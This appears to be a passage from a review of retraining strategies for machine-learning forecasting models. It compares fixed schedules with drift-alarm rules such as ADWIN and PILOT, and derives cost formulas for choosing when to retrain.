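*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compares retraining monthly with retraining on an alarm for forecasts of computers' processor and memory use. Using alarms halved the number of retrainings for every machine, but made the forecasts more accurate for some machines and less accurate for others.

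*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) limited each retraining rule to the same maximum of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The models sorted observations into two classes instead of forecasting demand, but the timing problem is the same. Each artificial stream had 5,000 observations before the break and 5,000 after it. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the break, for models that stay fixed between retrainings. The adaptive-window rule, ADWIN, raises an alarm when the average error differs between two parts of a recent window.

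| Rule | Sudden break | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Adaptive window | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Retraining on a fixed schedule beat retraining at an error threshold by a wide margin, except when the data kept switching between two states. In that case the schedule did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The threshold rule lost mainly because it used up its limited number of retrainings on false alarms. It retrained when the error rate over 200 observations exceeded 27%. That is only about one standard deviation above the normal rate of 23.8%, because an average over 200 such observations has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. When new models took effect quickly, the rule used an average of 11.7 retrainings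 before the break and had none left afterwards.

Slow deployment happened to fix the problem because the simulation allowed no new retraining while another was in progress. With a delay of 520 observations, the threshold's accuracy after a sudden break rose from 49% to 72%, slightly above the schedule's average. A minimum gap between retrainings would have the same effect. When Dasari also let the models learn from every new observation, none of the rules made a practically important difference. This fits the results for continuous adaptation in the previous section, although the model was a simple linear one that received the correct answer immediately.

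In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Kwak, Jung and Park (2026) propose a retraining rule that tries to anticipate bad forecasts. A small neural network uses recent errors to predict whether the average squared error will be higher over the next 48 hours than over the last 48. The system retrains when this prediction is unusually high, with at least 100 hours between retrainings. The researchers tested the rule with three forecasting models on eight public datasets, including electricity use and road traffic.

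Their rule, PILOT, had the best average rank for all three models, but its advantage over a fixed schedule was small and uneven. Averaged over the eight datasets, its squared error was 1.4% lower than the schedule's for one model, 0.2% lower for another and 0.3% higher for the third. In individual cases, it ranged from 5.5% lower to 12.5% higher.

Kwak and colleagues also compared PILOT with the same number of retrainings spread evenly over the test period, a comparison missing from the London study. With the one model they tried, PILOT was more accurate on seven of the eight datasets. But the evenly spaced retrainings did surprisingly badly. On one set of hourly electricity-transformer data, about 17 of them produced a squared error of 0.562, while the ordinary schedule, with 16, produced 0.451. The paper does not explain why such similar schedules have errors that differ by a quarter. Until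 someone explains this, the ordinary schedule is the more credible baseline, and PILOT's error of 0.450 is only 0.001 lower.

### Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of waiting

A platform can choose its schedule by a simple calculation. Let c be the cost of one retraining, and suppose that each day of a model's age adds g to the daily cost of its errors. With a retraining every n days, the average daily cost is about

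c/n + g·n/2

which is lowest when

n = √(2c/g)

In London, each retraining costs about $3.33 per borough: $3.24 for an engineer's three-minute manual check and 9 cents for computing. If g is 10 cents, the best retraining interval is eight days with the manual check and between one and two days without it. Automating the check would therefore change the best schedule far more than a better detector could. The platform can estimate g from its own history by running models of different ages on the same days and comparing the cost of their errors.

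An alarm is useful if it justifies retraining before the next scheduled date. That is the case when

p × s × d > c

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, s is the daily saving from a retrained model and d is the number of days until the next scheduled retraining. Suppose that one alarm in seven is real, that retraining after a real break saves $10 a day, and that the next scheduled date is three days away. The expected saving is $4.29, so the platform should retrain at once. If the next date is two days away, the expected saving is $2.86 and it should wait. With daily retraining, an alarm saves nothing unless it also changes which data the model uses. With a six-monthly schedule, almost any alarm is worth acting on.

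The saving s is only the part of the break's damage that retraining removes. It may be small on the first night, when there is little post-break data. Waiting a day has a benefit as well as a drawback, because tomorrow's model will have twice as much post-break data.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the whole sequence of decisions as one problem. The total cost over T periods is the cost of all retrainings plus the cost of all prediction errors. They prove that the best plan contains at most

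T − √(c/G)

retrainings, where G is the most that one period's newer training data can save in any single period. If a retraining costs £200 and G is 50p a day, the square root is 20, so a platform planning for 20 days or less should not retrain at all. The limit is loose for longer plans, since it still allows 40 retrainings in 60 days. It also offers little protection against needless retraining where breaks are possible, because a single large break makes G large.

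Regol and colleagues choose retraining dates by predicting the future errors of both the current model and models not yet trained, allowing for the uncertainty in those predictions. They criticise ordinary drift detectors for leaving out the cost of retraining, which leads to far too many retrainings when that cost is high. Their method had lower total costs than the alternatives on seven classification datasets. An adapted version ranked behind the fixed schedule for all three models in forecasting tests by Kwak and colleagues. That ranking used only squared errors, so it did not account for the retrainings the method avoided.
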